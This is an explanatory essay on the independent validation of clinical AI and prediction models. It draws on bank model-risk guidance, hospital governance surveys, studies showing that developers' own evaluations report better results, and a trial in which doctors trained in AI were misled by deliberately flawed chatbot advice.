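Rao may judge other people's models very well even if she judges her own poorly. Suppose the safety committee asks Dr Lindqvist, a kidney specialist at another hospital, to review the deterioration model. Lindqvist has built a model that predicts kidney failure, which has to work from the moment a patient arrives because the first drugs a patient gets may harm the kidneys. When she reads Rao's test plan, she immediately asks about the patients with less than twelve hours of data. She needn't be cleverer or more honest than Rao to think of this question, because she has struggled with different problems and none of her papers depends on the answer.

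People who favour this arrangement would still have experts review models, but only models that other people built. American banks have the most experience with this.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what an investment is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, blames the 2008 financial crisis partly on models that were confidently wrong and that too few independent people had challenged. In 2011, two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks to subject their models to effective challenge. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7, made this depend on competence, incentives and influence, now called expertise, independence and standing.

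Expertise includes technical skill and familiarity with the work the model is for. A nurse on Rao's committee could ask what happens to new arrivals, but someone has to rerun the test with those patients included. Experience of building models is especially useful for what banks call benchmarking, in which a reviewer compares a model with an alternative. Lindqvist could build a simple score from pulse and breathing rate in a few days. If it did about as well as Rao's model, the committee would have to ask why the model needed to be more complex.

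Under the 2011 guidance, validators are generally independent if they are not responsible for developing or using the model and have no stake in whether it passes. Rao meets none of these conditions, since she built the model, takes the calls it generates and has a paper about it under review. Her intensive-care colleagues had no part in building it, but they use it too. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users tend to challenge only what affects their own results, and are less likely to question an outcome that favours them. If earlier calls make the night shift easier, Rao's colleagues may not ask how the false alarms burden the ward nurses.

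Standing is the power to get something done about a fault. Validators need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and a boss senior enough to make the bank act. The agencies suggested looking for a record of models that the bank had changed after validation. A hospital committee could apply the same test to itself. If it has reviewed thirty models and never restricted or altered one, either the models were unusually good or the committee has little influence.

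In SR 11-7, the agencies accepted that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party critically reviews that work and carries out further checks. They called the developer an important source of information, but not one a bank could treat as objective or rely on alone. Under this approach, Rao could run many of the tests herself, and Lindqvist would choose which ones to repeat and what to add.

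The accountants' code would count a colleague's review of Rao's model as the hospital reviewing its own work. The bank supervisors were more lenient and let a bank's own employees validate its models. This may work partly because model risk is, in the agencies' words, "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". If a loan model is wrong, the bank loses money, so its senior managers have a reason to want the fault found. When Rao's model misses someone, the patient suffers most of the harm, and the hospital may never find out. A hospital therefore has a stronger reason than a bank to bring in an outside reviewer.

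### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still says that effective challenge requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. It also still mentions possible conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. But the agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure".

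The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), describes independence as "de-emphasized", because SR 11-7 had gone into detail about separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their authority to challenge developers. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since the agencies had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and should be judged by actions and outcomes.

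The agencies also expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old threshold was $1 billion. The guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not complying, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. It would still apply to a model like Rao's at a bank, because that model only calculates a risk score.

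Supporters of the change argue that the old framework had become too demanding. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech that supervisors had stretched SR 11-7 beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach (Bowman (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*). According to PYMNTS, the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, complained that applying the old framework to generative and adaptive AI had delayed approvals by up to nine months. The institute wanted lower-risk models exempted from burdensome independent validation. The president of the American Bankers Association called the new guidance "necessary, practical and actionable", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

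Some senior model risk executives at American banks, whose departments check the banks' models, opposed the Bank Policy Institute's call to repeal SR 11-7, Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. They had an interest too, since the guidance was a large part of why their departments existed. The opinion article in American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 fitted large language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. The article points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, but neither was designed to challenge what it reviewed.

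Banks can still choose to be strict about validation. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating generative AI models by default before the agencies withdrew SR 11-7, according to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* The agencies plan to ask banks how they use AI, which may lead to new guidance. By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

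The agencies are right that separating the roles doesn't guarantee a rigorous review. A validator in another department who only reruns the developer's script and signs a form hasn't challenged the model, and a blunt colleague at the next desk might do far better. But a committee can check that the roles are separate before a review begins, whereas it can judge rigor only afterwards, and only if its members understand the model well enough to know what a rigorous review would have included. Rao's committee turned to her because nobody else in the hospital understood the model that well. A committee in that position should insist on separate roles, because it can verify that part of a good review for itself.

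None of these arguments includes a count of the faults that independent validators caught or missed. Banks have a well-developed design that hospitals could copy, but much less evidence of how well it works.

### Who oversees AI in American hospitals

Chang and colleagues found in a federal survey brief that half of the American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had developed some of their models themselves. About three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating models, such as an AI committee, department leaders or IT staff, and a quarter named four.

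Chang and colleagues compare this with the "three lines of defense" in finance. The first line is the staff who run the business, the second is the risk managers who check them, and the third is the internal auditors, who check whether the first two are doing their jobs. The value of this system depends on the second and third lines not simply accepting what the first tells them. The comparison is generous to hospitals, because in the survey they reported which bodies were accountable, but not whether any of those bodies did its own checking.

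Suppose Rao writes a four-page report on her model. Her head of department, who encouraged the project, reads it and agrees. The IT staff confirm that the software runs and doesn't slow down the records system. The AI committee, which Rao joined because she knows about AI, notes that the department and IT have approved the model, and approves it too. Three bodies have now signed off on one test, which left out the new arrivals. The extra signatures may do harm by making her report look better supported than it is.

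Sharing responsibility can also mean that nobody takes it. In the 2024 survey, 15% of hospitals that used predictive AI answered "don't know" when asked whether they had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 18% gave that answer about monitoring after deployment. *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) quotes a British clinical scientist as saying there was little point in planning how to monitor AI "until someone agrees whose responsibility it is".

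Ganesh and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the United States and Britain, most of them radiology staff with experience of AI governance, and found that some committees could block a tool while others could only advise. One American participant's committee seldom rejected anything, partly because it feared that clinicians would find ways around it. The most rigorous committees tested and monitored tools themselves. Others relied on a tool's "clinical champion", or on the person who wanted to buy it, to monitor the tool and report back. A champion has argued for the tool in front of colleagues and may be reluctant to tell them it isn't working, even if someone else built it and the champion has no design decisions of their own to overlook.

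Much of this work was voluntary, and hospitals sometimes gave it to medical students and residents. A resident may be able to find a fault in a consultant's model, but telling the consultant is harder, especially if the resident will soon need a reference. Nearly all the American participants came from academic medical centres, which tend to have more money and expertise than other hospitals, so oversight elsewhere is probably weaker.

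### Separating the roles in Rao's hospital

When deciding whether to extend Rao's model to more wards, the committee could still draw on her knowledge but have other people make the decisions in which her stake matters most.

People who will have to live with the alerts should set the pass mark. A group of ward nurses, an intensive-care consultant other than Rao and perhaps a former patient could decide how many deteriorating patients the model must catch, how early, and how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose two patients a day deteriorate on the new wards. If the model catches one of them and produces eight alerts for each patient it catches, nurses will phone intensive care eight times a day, and seven of the calls will be unnecessary. The nurses can say whether that is tolerable. Rao can tell the group what is technically feasible, but she already knows how the model did on old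 records, so she would be tempted to set the pass mark just below that.

The hospital should then run a silent trial on the new wards. In a silent trial, which some hospitals call shadow mode, the model scores patients hour by hour but the staff treating them can't see the scores. Alerts therefore can't prompt early treatment that makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. The model also has to work with whatever data have arrived by each hour. The Federal Reserve and OCC set a similar rule for banks' forecasting models in 2011, writing that good results on records set aside during development were no substitute for comparing forecasts with outcomes from a separate period.

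A hospital analyst could run the trial, and Lindqvist would write the plan and count every patient from the moment of arrival. Rao would hand over the code and a description of how she made her choices, and answer questions in writing. If she found a bug halfway through, she could fix it, but if the fix changed any scores, the trial would have to start again. Otherwise the committee would be approving a model that nobody had tested from beginning to end.

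Some patients will get worse during the trial after the model has silently flagged them. They will receive the same care as they would have without the model, but an analyst who watched the scores live would have to choose between ruining the trial and saying nothing. It would be better for the analyst to look only at totals, on dates agreed beforehand. A silent trial also can't show whether nurses will act on the alerts, so some of the hospitals that Ganesh and colleagues describe follow it with a small live rollout and ask the staff what went wrong.

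Rao should see Lindqvist's report before the committee does, so that she can correct factual errors, and the committee should read her corrections alongside the original. At the meeting she would answer questions, then leave before the discussion and the vote. Anyone who co-wrote her paper would do the same, as would, probably, the head of department who encouraged the project. If Rao is not in the room, members who have to keep working with her will find it easier to say that the model isn't good enough.

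Once the model is live, the monthly figures should go to the committee and to Rao at the same time. They should include patients who went to intensive care without an alert, because those cases would otherwise go unnoticed, and alerts that nurses dismissed. Bank supervisors treated frequent staff overrides of a model as a warning sign, and a high rate of dismissals would mean that either the threshold is wrong or the nurses have stopped paying attention. Rao is probably the best person to explain a sudden change, such as one caused by the laboratory's new analyser, but she shouldn't decide which figures the committee sees. A radiation oncologist told Ganesh and colleagues that getting a tool approved takes so much effort that surveillance afterwards becomes "an afterthought", so the analyst needs paid hours for surveillance set aside before the launch.

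The senior nurse on duty and the consultant on call should both be able to suspend the alerts without waiting for the committee's monthly meeting. Rao should have the same power, but only the committee should be able to turn the model back on. Because Rao has a stake in keeping the model running, she probably has a good reason if she wants to stop it. The wards would also need a fallback, such as the observation charts they used before, because staff who have relied on alerts for a year may have got out of the habit of looking for trouble themselves.

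### What the rules require

Few rules would force Rao's hospital to do any of this. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals make devices, including software, for their own use without the outside certification that many commercial products need. The hospital must still meet the general safety requirements and have a quality management system. It must also explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, publish a declaration about the device, and review experience from clinical use. The hospital can meet all these requirements without appointing a reviewer who took no part in building the device.

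In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued revised guidance on which clinical decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. "Independently" here means that the clinician using the software can check the reasoning instead of relying mainly on the output. That clinician may have a stake in the software, so Rao herself could be the independent reviewer at the bedside. The guidance doesn't require a hospital to have anyone else validate a model it has built, and for now, separating the roles is mostly up to hospitals.

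### When a good reviewer is hard to find

In a small specialty, reviewers may have reasons to be lenient. If only a dozen people in the country build models for children's heart surgery, the reviewer may have trained with the builder, hope to work in the builder's department, or expect the builder to review the reviewer's model next year. The committee can reduce the problem by choosing the reviewer itself and by not letting two builders review each other's models. It can also divide the review among people from different fields, since many faults in models are not specific to one field. A kidney specialist or a statistician can find missing patients in heart surgery data. Questions such as whether the recorded outcome is the one that matters need a heart surgeon, but the committee can choose one who doesn't build models.

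A reviewer who builds a rival model has the opposite incentive. If Lindqvist also had a deterioration model and hoped to sell it to Rao's hospital, she would gain from finding faults in Rao's. This is usually less dangerous than friendship, because Rao can rerun the analysis and rebut a false report, but the committee has nothing to check when a friend overlooks a fault. Some of the Michigan researchers who exposed the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model had built prediction models themselves, and Epic was able to dispute their findings in public.

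Rivals can still do damage by demanding standards that no model could meet or by borrowing ideas from unpublished code. Fixing a pass mark in advance helps with the first problem, because the reviewer then reports only whether the model reached it. Confidentiality agreements may help with the second. Neither measure helps if rivals share the same assumptions. If everyone who builds deterioration models learned to treat transfer to intensive care as the sign that a patient has deteriorated, a rival will probably accept that label as readily as Rao did, even though a transfer also depends on whether a bed is free. The committee therefore needs a ward nurse or a doctor from another field as well as a second builder.

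Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Chang and colleagues report that only 37% of independent American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those that belonged to a larger system. A radiologist at a non-academic hospital told Ganesh and colleagues that the hospital lacked the resources to check performance and so trusted vendors to report it, but that an independent body would be better. Bank supervisors have largely expected less of small banks, whose failure usually matters less to the financial system. That reasoning doesn't apply to medicine, because a missed deterioration is just as bad for a patient in a small hospital as in a large one.

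A small hospital can still buy a limited review. Rao could do and document most of the testing, and Lindqvist could spend two or three days choosing a few results to reproduce and looking for patients missing from the data. Several hospitals could share a paid reviewer, or a national body could review models for all of them, as some of the British participants in Ganesh's study wanted. If none of this is possible, the hospital can limit the model's use. Under SR 11-7, banks that couldn't complete a validation were expected to record the fact, tell the model's users and add other controls. Rao's hospital could keep the model on the wards where it already runs, tell nurses there that nobody independent has tested it, and wait for an independent test before extending it to other wards.

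## Whether developers' own evaluations overstate how well their tools work

If Rao's hospital can't find an outside reviewer, the safety committee may have only her own results. Researchers have compared developers' evaluations with other people's in two fields, clinical decision support and tools for predicting violence, and developers reported better results in both. How far the committee should discount Rao's results depends on the reason for this gap as well as its size. If developers exaggerate how well their tools work, the committee should distrust her figures. If tools really do work better while their developers are around, her figures may be correct, but the committee shouldn't expect the same results on wards where she isn't present.

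### Trials of decision support

In a typical trial of decision support, some clinicians get the software's advice, others don't, and researchers compare the care their patients receive. One trial in New Zealand tested an icon that flashed on a family doctor's screen until the doctor marked a patient's diabetes screening as complete.

*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg et al., 2005) reviewed 97 controlled trials that measured how well practitioners did their work, such as whether they ordered a recommended test. Practitioners did better with the software in 74% of the trials run by its developers, but in only 28% of the rest. Outsiders ran only about 20 of the trials, judging by these percentages. Only 7 of the 52 trials that looked at patients' health found an improvement, which is too few for a useful comparison between developers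 and outsiders.

Developers may have tested different kinds of system from those that other evaluators tested. To allow for this, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, ran a regression on 162 randomised trials, 150 of which had enough data for the final analysis. The regression held constant whether the system also advised patients, whether it made clinicians give a reason for overriding it, and whether its advice appeared inside the electronic record. The odds of success were then 4.35 times as high when a system's developers ran the trial.

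Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 4.35 doesn't mean that success is about four times as likely. A trial with a 40% chance of success has odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.35 gives odds of 2.9, or a chance of about 74%. In this example, the developer's trial is a little less than twice as likely to succeed.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.66 to 11.44. From the same 40%, the low end would raise the chance of success to 53% and the high end to 88%. Roshanov's analysis is not fully independent confirmation of the 2005 review, because Garg is an author of both and the two probably share many trials.

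Roshanov and colleagues counted a system as successful if it produced a statistically significant improvement in its main measure, however small. These improvements are often small. In a later review of 122 trials, *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) found that the software raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Trials with fewer patients than the median reported gains 3.7 points larger than the others. This could be because small trials with poor results tend to stay unpublished, although small trials may also differ in other ways.

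Only 21% of the systems in Roshanov's trials were commercial products. The finding is therefore mostly about systems from outside industry, like Rao's, and may not hold for a vendor's product.

### Violence risk tools

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals use violence risk tools to judge how likely someone is to offend again. Some tools add up points using a fixed formula, while others list factors for a professional to weigh before rating the risk as low, moderate or high. The tools' designers can earn money from manuals, training courses and work as expert witnesses, and their reputations rise if the tool does well.

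*Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008) examined three tools that use a formula to score people's risk of reoffending. The correlation between people's scores and whether they reoffended was 0.37 in studies by the tools' developers and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The gap remained when Blair and colleagues excluded the studies that first validated each tool, which matters because a tool nearly always does well the first time it is tested.

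A later and larger analysis, *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013), covered nine tools, 83 studies and 30,165 people. (This is Jay Singh, not the Karandeep Singh who tested Epic's sepsis model.) It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A useless tool scores 1. Studies by a tool's designers had a combined ratio of 6.22, compared with 3.08 for independent studies.

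Suppose a tool has a specificity of 70%, meaning that it wrongly flags 30 of every 100 non-offenders. The odds of flagging a non-offender are then 30 to 70, or 0.43. With a diagnostic odds ratio of 6.22, the odds of flagging a future offender are 6.22 times that, or 2.67, which gives a sensitivity (the share of future offenders whom the tool flags) of about 73%. With a ratio of 3.08, the sensitivity is about 57%. For the same number of false alarms, a prison that relied on the designers' studies would therefore expect to identify about 16 more of every 100 future offenders than one that relied on the independent studies.

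These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Only 12 of the 104 groups of offenders came from designers' studies, with no more than three for any one tool. The gap also depended on where Singh and colleagues set the cut-off. It appeared when they counted people at moderate or high risk as flagged, but when they counted only those at high risk, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.31).

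They also adjusted for the type of offence and the offenders' average age and ethnicity, and the result became borderline (p = 0.08). They took this as a hint that designers might have studied different kinds of offender. But the estimated gap grew slightly after the adjustment and became less certain, which easily happens when a regression includes several factors and only a dozen samples.

None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed that connection, although 6 of the 16 journals involved asked authors to declare conflicts of interest. Some authors may have disclosed it to a journal that didn't publish the disclosure. Translators wrote 15 of the 25 studies, and when Singh and colleagues counted translators as designers, the authorship effect was no longer statistically significant.

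### Allegiance or fidelity?

Psychologists call a researcher's attachment to a method "allegiance". Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey, who helped design two of the three tools that Blair studied, asked in a 2010 reply whether allegiance or fidelity explained designers' better results. Fidelity is how closely assessors use a tool as its designers intended. If designers train their assessors well and follow the manual exactly, their better results may show what the tool can do.

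According to Singh and colleagues, the reply by Harris and his co-authors added unpublished studies, removed studies that had counted the same offenders twice, and used the AUC. Results were then similar whether or not a designer had taken part. Singh and colleagues fairly object that Harris and his co-authors did not test the difference statistically, so they could have missed a moderate gap. Their objection to the AUC is less convincing, because the AUC takes every cut-off into account and their own result held at only one of two cut-offs.

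Nearly everyone in this dispute had a tool or a supervisor to defend. Designers of other violence tools supervised a master's thesis that found no authorship effect. On the other side, Seena Fazel later helped to develop a tool called OxRec. His review, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), notes that studies with developers among their authors typically reported higher AUCs, though it doesn't formally test this. The review leaves developers' studies out of its main results for other people's tools. It then compares those tools unfavourably with OxRec, whose AUC of 0.76 comes from a paper by OxRec's own developers.

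Fidelity could plausibly explain the results of the decision support trials. A developer who works in the clinic can fix a bug on the second day, show the nurses what an alert means, and persuade a sceptical consultant to try the tool for a month. Roshanov and colleagues couldn't measure user training, leadership or institutional support, so they couldn't rule out this explanation.

The evidence on fidelity is limited for the violence tools. Singh and colleagues found that neither assessors' training nor agreement between assessors explained the gap, but training was reported for only 37 of the 104 samples. A better test is to have outsiders follow the manual exactly. Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014) did this with one of Harris's tools in *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*. They followed 206 men for seven years after release in Zurich and met all 12 of their criteria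 for matching the original Canadian study, including trained assessors and no missing items.

The tool still ranked offenders fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, but its estimates of each person's risk were far too high. In a group with a published risk of 44%, 19% committed a new violent offence, and in a group with a published risk of 55%, 32% did. The estimates came from the records of Canadian offenders, and careful use couldn't correct for differences between them and the Swiss offenders in the study. This single study had no comparison group in which the tool was used carelessly, so it can't show how much fidelity improves performance, but it does show that some performance is lost for other reasons.

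Designers' results may look better partly because designers test a tool on the kind of people they built it for. Outsiders are more likely to test it on women, on teenagers or in another country. A hospital that wants to use a model on an unusual group of patients should give more weight to an outsider's result than to the designer's, even if the designer's is honest.

### How bias could produce the gap

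The remaining explanations involve bias, most of which does not require dishonesty. *Allegiance Effects in Assessment* (Lilienfeld and Jones, 2008), a commentary on Blair's paper, describes several ways such bias could arise.

Designers may choose not to submit studies with disappointing results. Rejection by journals would affect designers and outsiders alike, so unpublished studies could produce a difference between the two groups' published results only through decisions not to submit. Designers may also publish a study but leave out the measures on which the tool did badly. In medical trials, about 20% of outcomes went unreported, and those were about twice as likely to be non-significant as significant. Among authors who said they had reported everything, 32% had mentioned an outcome in their methods that was missing from their results.

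Analysts make many smaller choices, such as how to fill in missing values and which patients to exclude. Rao, for example, dropped patients with less than twelve hours of data. Lilienfeld and Jones add that researchers recheck their work more readily when the result disappoints them. Rao probably didn't look for a bug when her AUC came out at 0.85, though she would have at 0.60.

Ordinary decisions about study design can produce a gap as large as the one between designers and independent researchers. In *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation*, Ban, Emparanza and colleagues (2016) analysed 287 tests of rules that doctors use to estimate risk. Diagnostic odds ratios were 2.2 times higher in studies with a case-control design, where researchers know how patients turned out before they apply the rule. Such studies can easily compare the very ill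 with the obviously well. The ratios were 1.9 times higher in small studies, and twice as high where researchers checked some predictions against a different standard from the rest. Rao would make that last mistake if she had a consultant review the notes of patients with high scores but relied on billing records for everyone else.

Ban and colleagues didn't look at who had run each study, so their results can't show that developers choose weaker designs. But the results do imply that an evaluator could double a tool's apparent performance by choosing a weaker design, without falsifying anything.

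Bias is hard to tell from fidelity, even with a test that Lilienfeld and Jones proposed. They suggested checking whether the authorship effect is larger for tools that leave more to the assessor's judgement. If it isn't, they argued, the effect probably arises later, when researchers analyse and report the data. Singh and colleagues found that the effect was, if anything, larger for tools with a fixed formula, but they read this as support for fidelity, because a formula goes wrong when people don't follow it exactly. With six designer samples of each type, the difference may well be due to chance, so neither reading deserves much weight.

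### Accuracy lost at a new hospital

Machine learning models usually do worse away from the hospital that supplied their data, and this ordinary loss of accuracy can easily be mistaken for bias. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical images and found that 81% did worse on outside data than on data from their original source. Those algorithms are now several generations old, but the problem remains. Yu and colleagues also warned that a better score on outside data can mean that the data were unrepresentative or had leaked into training.

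A drop like this says nothing about the honesty of whoever did the original test. To measure the effect of the tester, the patients have to stay the same. Suppose Rao and Lindqvist each test Rao's model at both their hospitals and get these (invented) AUCs:

| Who runs the test | Rao's hospital | Lindqvist's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rao | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Lindqvist | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Moving the model to another hospital lowers its score by 0.08, whoever tests it. Having Lindqvist run the test lowers it by another 0.04, perhaps because she counts the new arrivals. But a journal would usually publish only Rao's test at her own hospital and Lindqvist's at hers. Readers would see a fall from 0.85 to 0.73 and might blame all of it on Rao, although two-thirds of it came from the change of hospital. The fall in accuracy of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan also combined the effects of a new hospital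 and a new tester, along with a change in the definition of sepsis.

A comparison of two models that predict death within a year has the same difficulty. Doctors use such predictions to decide which patients to ask about their end-of-life wishes. In *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, Gensheimer et al. (2025) tested Epic's End of Life Care Index on patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford's clinics. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.86 for cancer patients, but Gensheimer et al. found 0.73. An academic model did better on the same patients, with 0.82.

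Gensheimer et al. had trained the academic model themselves at Stanford, on patients with metastatic cancer, using 4,279 variables that included phrases from doctors' notes. Epic had built its index for all adults, and had warned customers that it might suit cancer patients less well because it lacked information on the stage of their disease. Patients who are all seriously ill are also harder to rank than a mixture of mild and severe cases. Gensheimer et al. acknowledge most of this, and add that their model wouldn't work well at another hospital. The result is good evidence that a hospital should test a vendor's model on its own patients, but it does little to show that Epic exaggerated or that academics build better models than vendors.

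The paper also seems to contain an error that favours the authors' model. They set its threshold to flag 484 patients, as many as Epic's index flagged, and reported that 65% of the patients it flagged died within a year, compared with 38% of those Epic's index flagged. But 65% of 484 is about 315, which is more than the 297 patients in the entire analysis who died. The model's published sensitivity and specificity imply a figure of about 46%.

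Anyone can make a slip like this, and it doesn't affect the AUCs or change which model performed better. Still, Lilienfeld and Jones would expect this kind of error to go unnoticed, because it agreed with what Gensheimer et al. already believed. If the impossible figure had been for Epic's index, someone might have checked it. The team did publish anonymised patient data with the paper, so outsiders can look for mistakes the team missed.

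### Medical AI studies with and without the vendor

Few researchers have compared developers' studies of medical AI with independent ones, partly because there are too few independent studies. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) looked for published studies of 36 approved products that analyse images of the eye, and found 131. Only 37% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and only 8% compared one product directly with another. Seven of the products had no published evidence of performance.

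Some recent reviews split their results by vendor involvement, and the pattern is less consistent than in the older fields. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review from February 2026, covers AI that detects macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Specificity was 96% in studies with vendor involvement and 88% in those without, which means 4 false alarms rather than 12 for every 100 people without the disease. Sensitivity was 93% with vendor involvement and 89% without. Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.07 for specificity).

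*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a 2024 review, compared four industry-funded studies with 11 that had no industry funding. The programs found 94% of fractures in the funded studies and 89% in the others, but they also gave more false alarms in the funded studies, where specificity was 86% rather than 90%. A lower threshold for flagging a fracture would produce this pattern. A vendor that quoted only the percentage of fractures found would make its product look better than the full results justify.

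Industry funding may be associated with weaker methods even where it isn't clearly associated with better results. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, another review from February 2026, rated four of 44 studies at high risk of bias. All four were among the six that declared industry funding. But half of the 44 studies had no external validation, and most of those had no declared industry funding that could explain it.

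These reviews largely don't distinguish between studies a vendor paid for and studies its staff wrote, and most of the comparisons include only a few studies. Their results are consistent with authorship having a substantial effect in medical AI or none.

### Telling the explanations apart

Changing one thing at a time would give better evidence. To isolate the effect of the analysis, Rao could give her raw data to Lindqvist, who would test the model without having seen Rao's result. Both would use the same patients and software, so any difference in their results would have to come from their decisions about which patients to count and how. This is also the easiest test to run, and a hospital could do it in days.

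Testing the effect of fidelity requires an experiment on the wards. A hospital group could randomly assign some wards to get Rao's training and regular visits and others to get only the software and a manual, then have outsiders measure the results on all of them. If patients did better only on the wards she visited, her own trial would have been accurate, but the hospital would have learned that the benefit depended on her training and visits as well as her model.

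Researchers can detect unpublished failures only if they know the studies took place. Lilienfeld and Jones recommend a public register of every study an ethics committee approves, which would let researchers count the developers' evaluations that began but were never published. They concede that the register would only partly work, because authors can add or combine measures after approval. A hospital could more easily keep its own register of every model its staff have tested, including those they abandoned.

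Lilienfeld and Jones also suggest that people with opposing allegiances should run studies together and agree beforehand on what would count as success. In psychotherapy research, treatments tended to show smaller effects when the first and second authors favoured different therapies. This may be because a sceptical colleague restrains exaggeration, or because mixed teams deliver each therapy with less conviction.

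Fidelity explains less for a model like Rao's than for a violence tool, because software calculates the score and no assessor has to learn how. If her AUC is too high, the likely reasons are her choice of patients, outcome or analysis, and Lindqvist can check all of those from the records. Whether the alerts help patients, however, depends on whether nurses trust them and the intensive-care team comes when called, and both may be more likely where Rao works.

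Until someone repeats Rao's test, the committee could ask whether it would still want the model if its diagnostic odds ratio were half what she reports, roughly the gap that Singh and colleagues found. Suppose she reports that the model catches 80% of deteriorating patients at a specificity of 80%, which is a ratio of 16. At a ratio of 8 and the same specificity, the model would catch 67%. If the committee would reject a model that misses a third of these patients, it shouldn't extend this one based on her results alone.

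## Whether training in AI stops clinicians from following its errors

Suppose Lindqvist repeats Rao's test, finds the model accurate enough, and the committee extends its use to more wards. The model will still be wrong about some patients, who will depend on a clinician noticing the error. Rao's knowledge of how models fail may help her notice, but a tired doctor can stop paying attention even to a model she understands well. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice.

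### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual reference sources and, if they chose, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each case. Half the doctors got the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

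The scoring covered reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors listed three possible diagnoses for each case, with findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

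Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with unaltered advice also put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others.

The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because that figure is an average over all six cases and only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the rest could not have been misled by it.

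On the other hand, an AI that is badly wrong in half of all cases is much worse than any a hospital would knowingly use, so doctors on a real ward would see far fewer errors. They might also catch a smaller share of those errors, since a doctor who has seen 200 sensible recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one.

### What the trial can't show

Qazi and colleagues showed that 20 hours of training doesn't fully protect doctors from an AI's errors. They couldn't show whether it helps, because they had no untrained group. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, which would mean the course helped a lot, or they might have lost the same 14 as the trained doctors. The team's other trials don't show this either, because the researchers trained all 60 doctors in an earlier trial of access to AI, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained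 physicians*, and all 72 in a 2026 trial that used ChatGPT-5.1 to test a prompt to be cautious.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign doctors at random to take the course or not, give half of each group flawed advice, and compare the gap between the halves in one group with the gap in the other. This would take a much bigger trial, because showing that training shrinks the gap by a given number of points requires about four times as many doctors as showing that a gap of that size exists.

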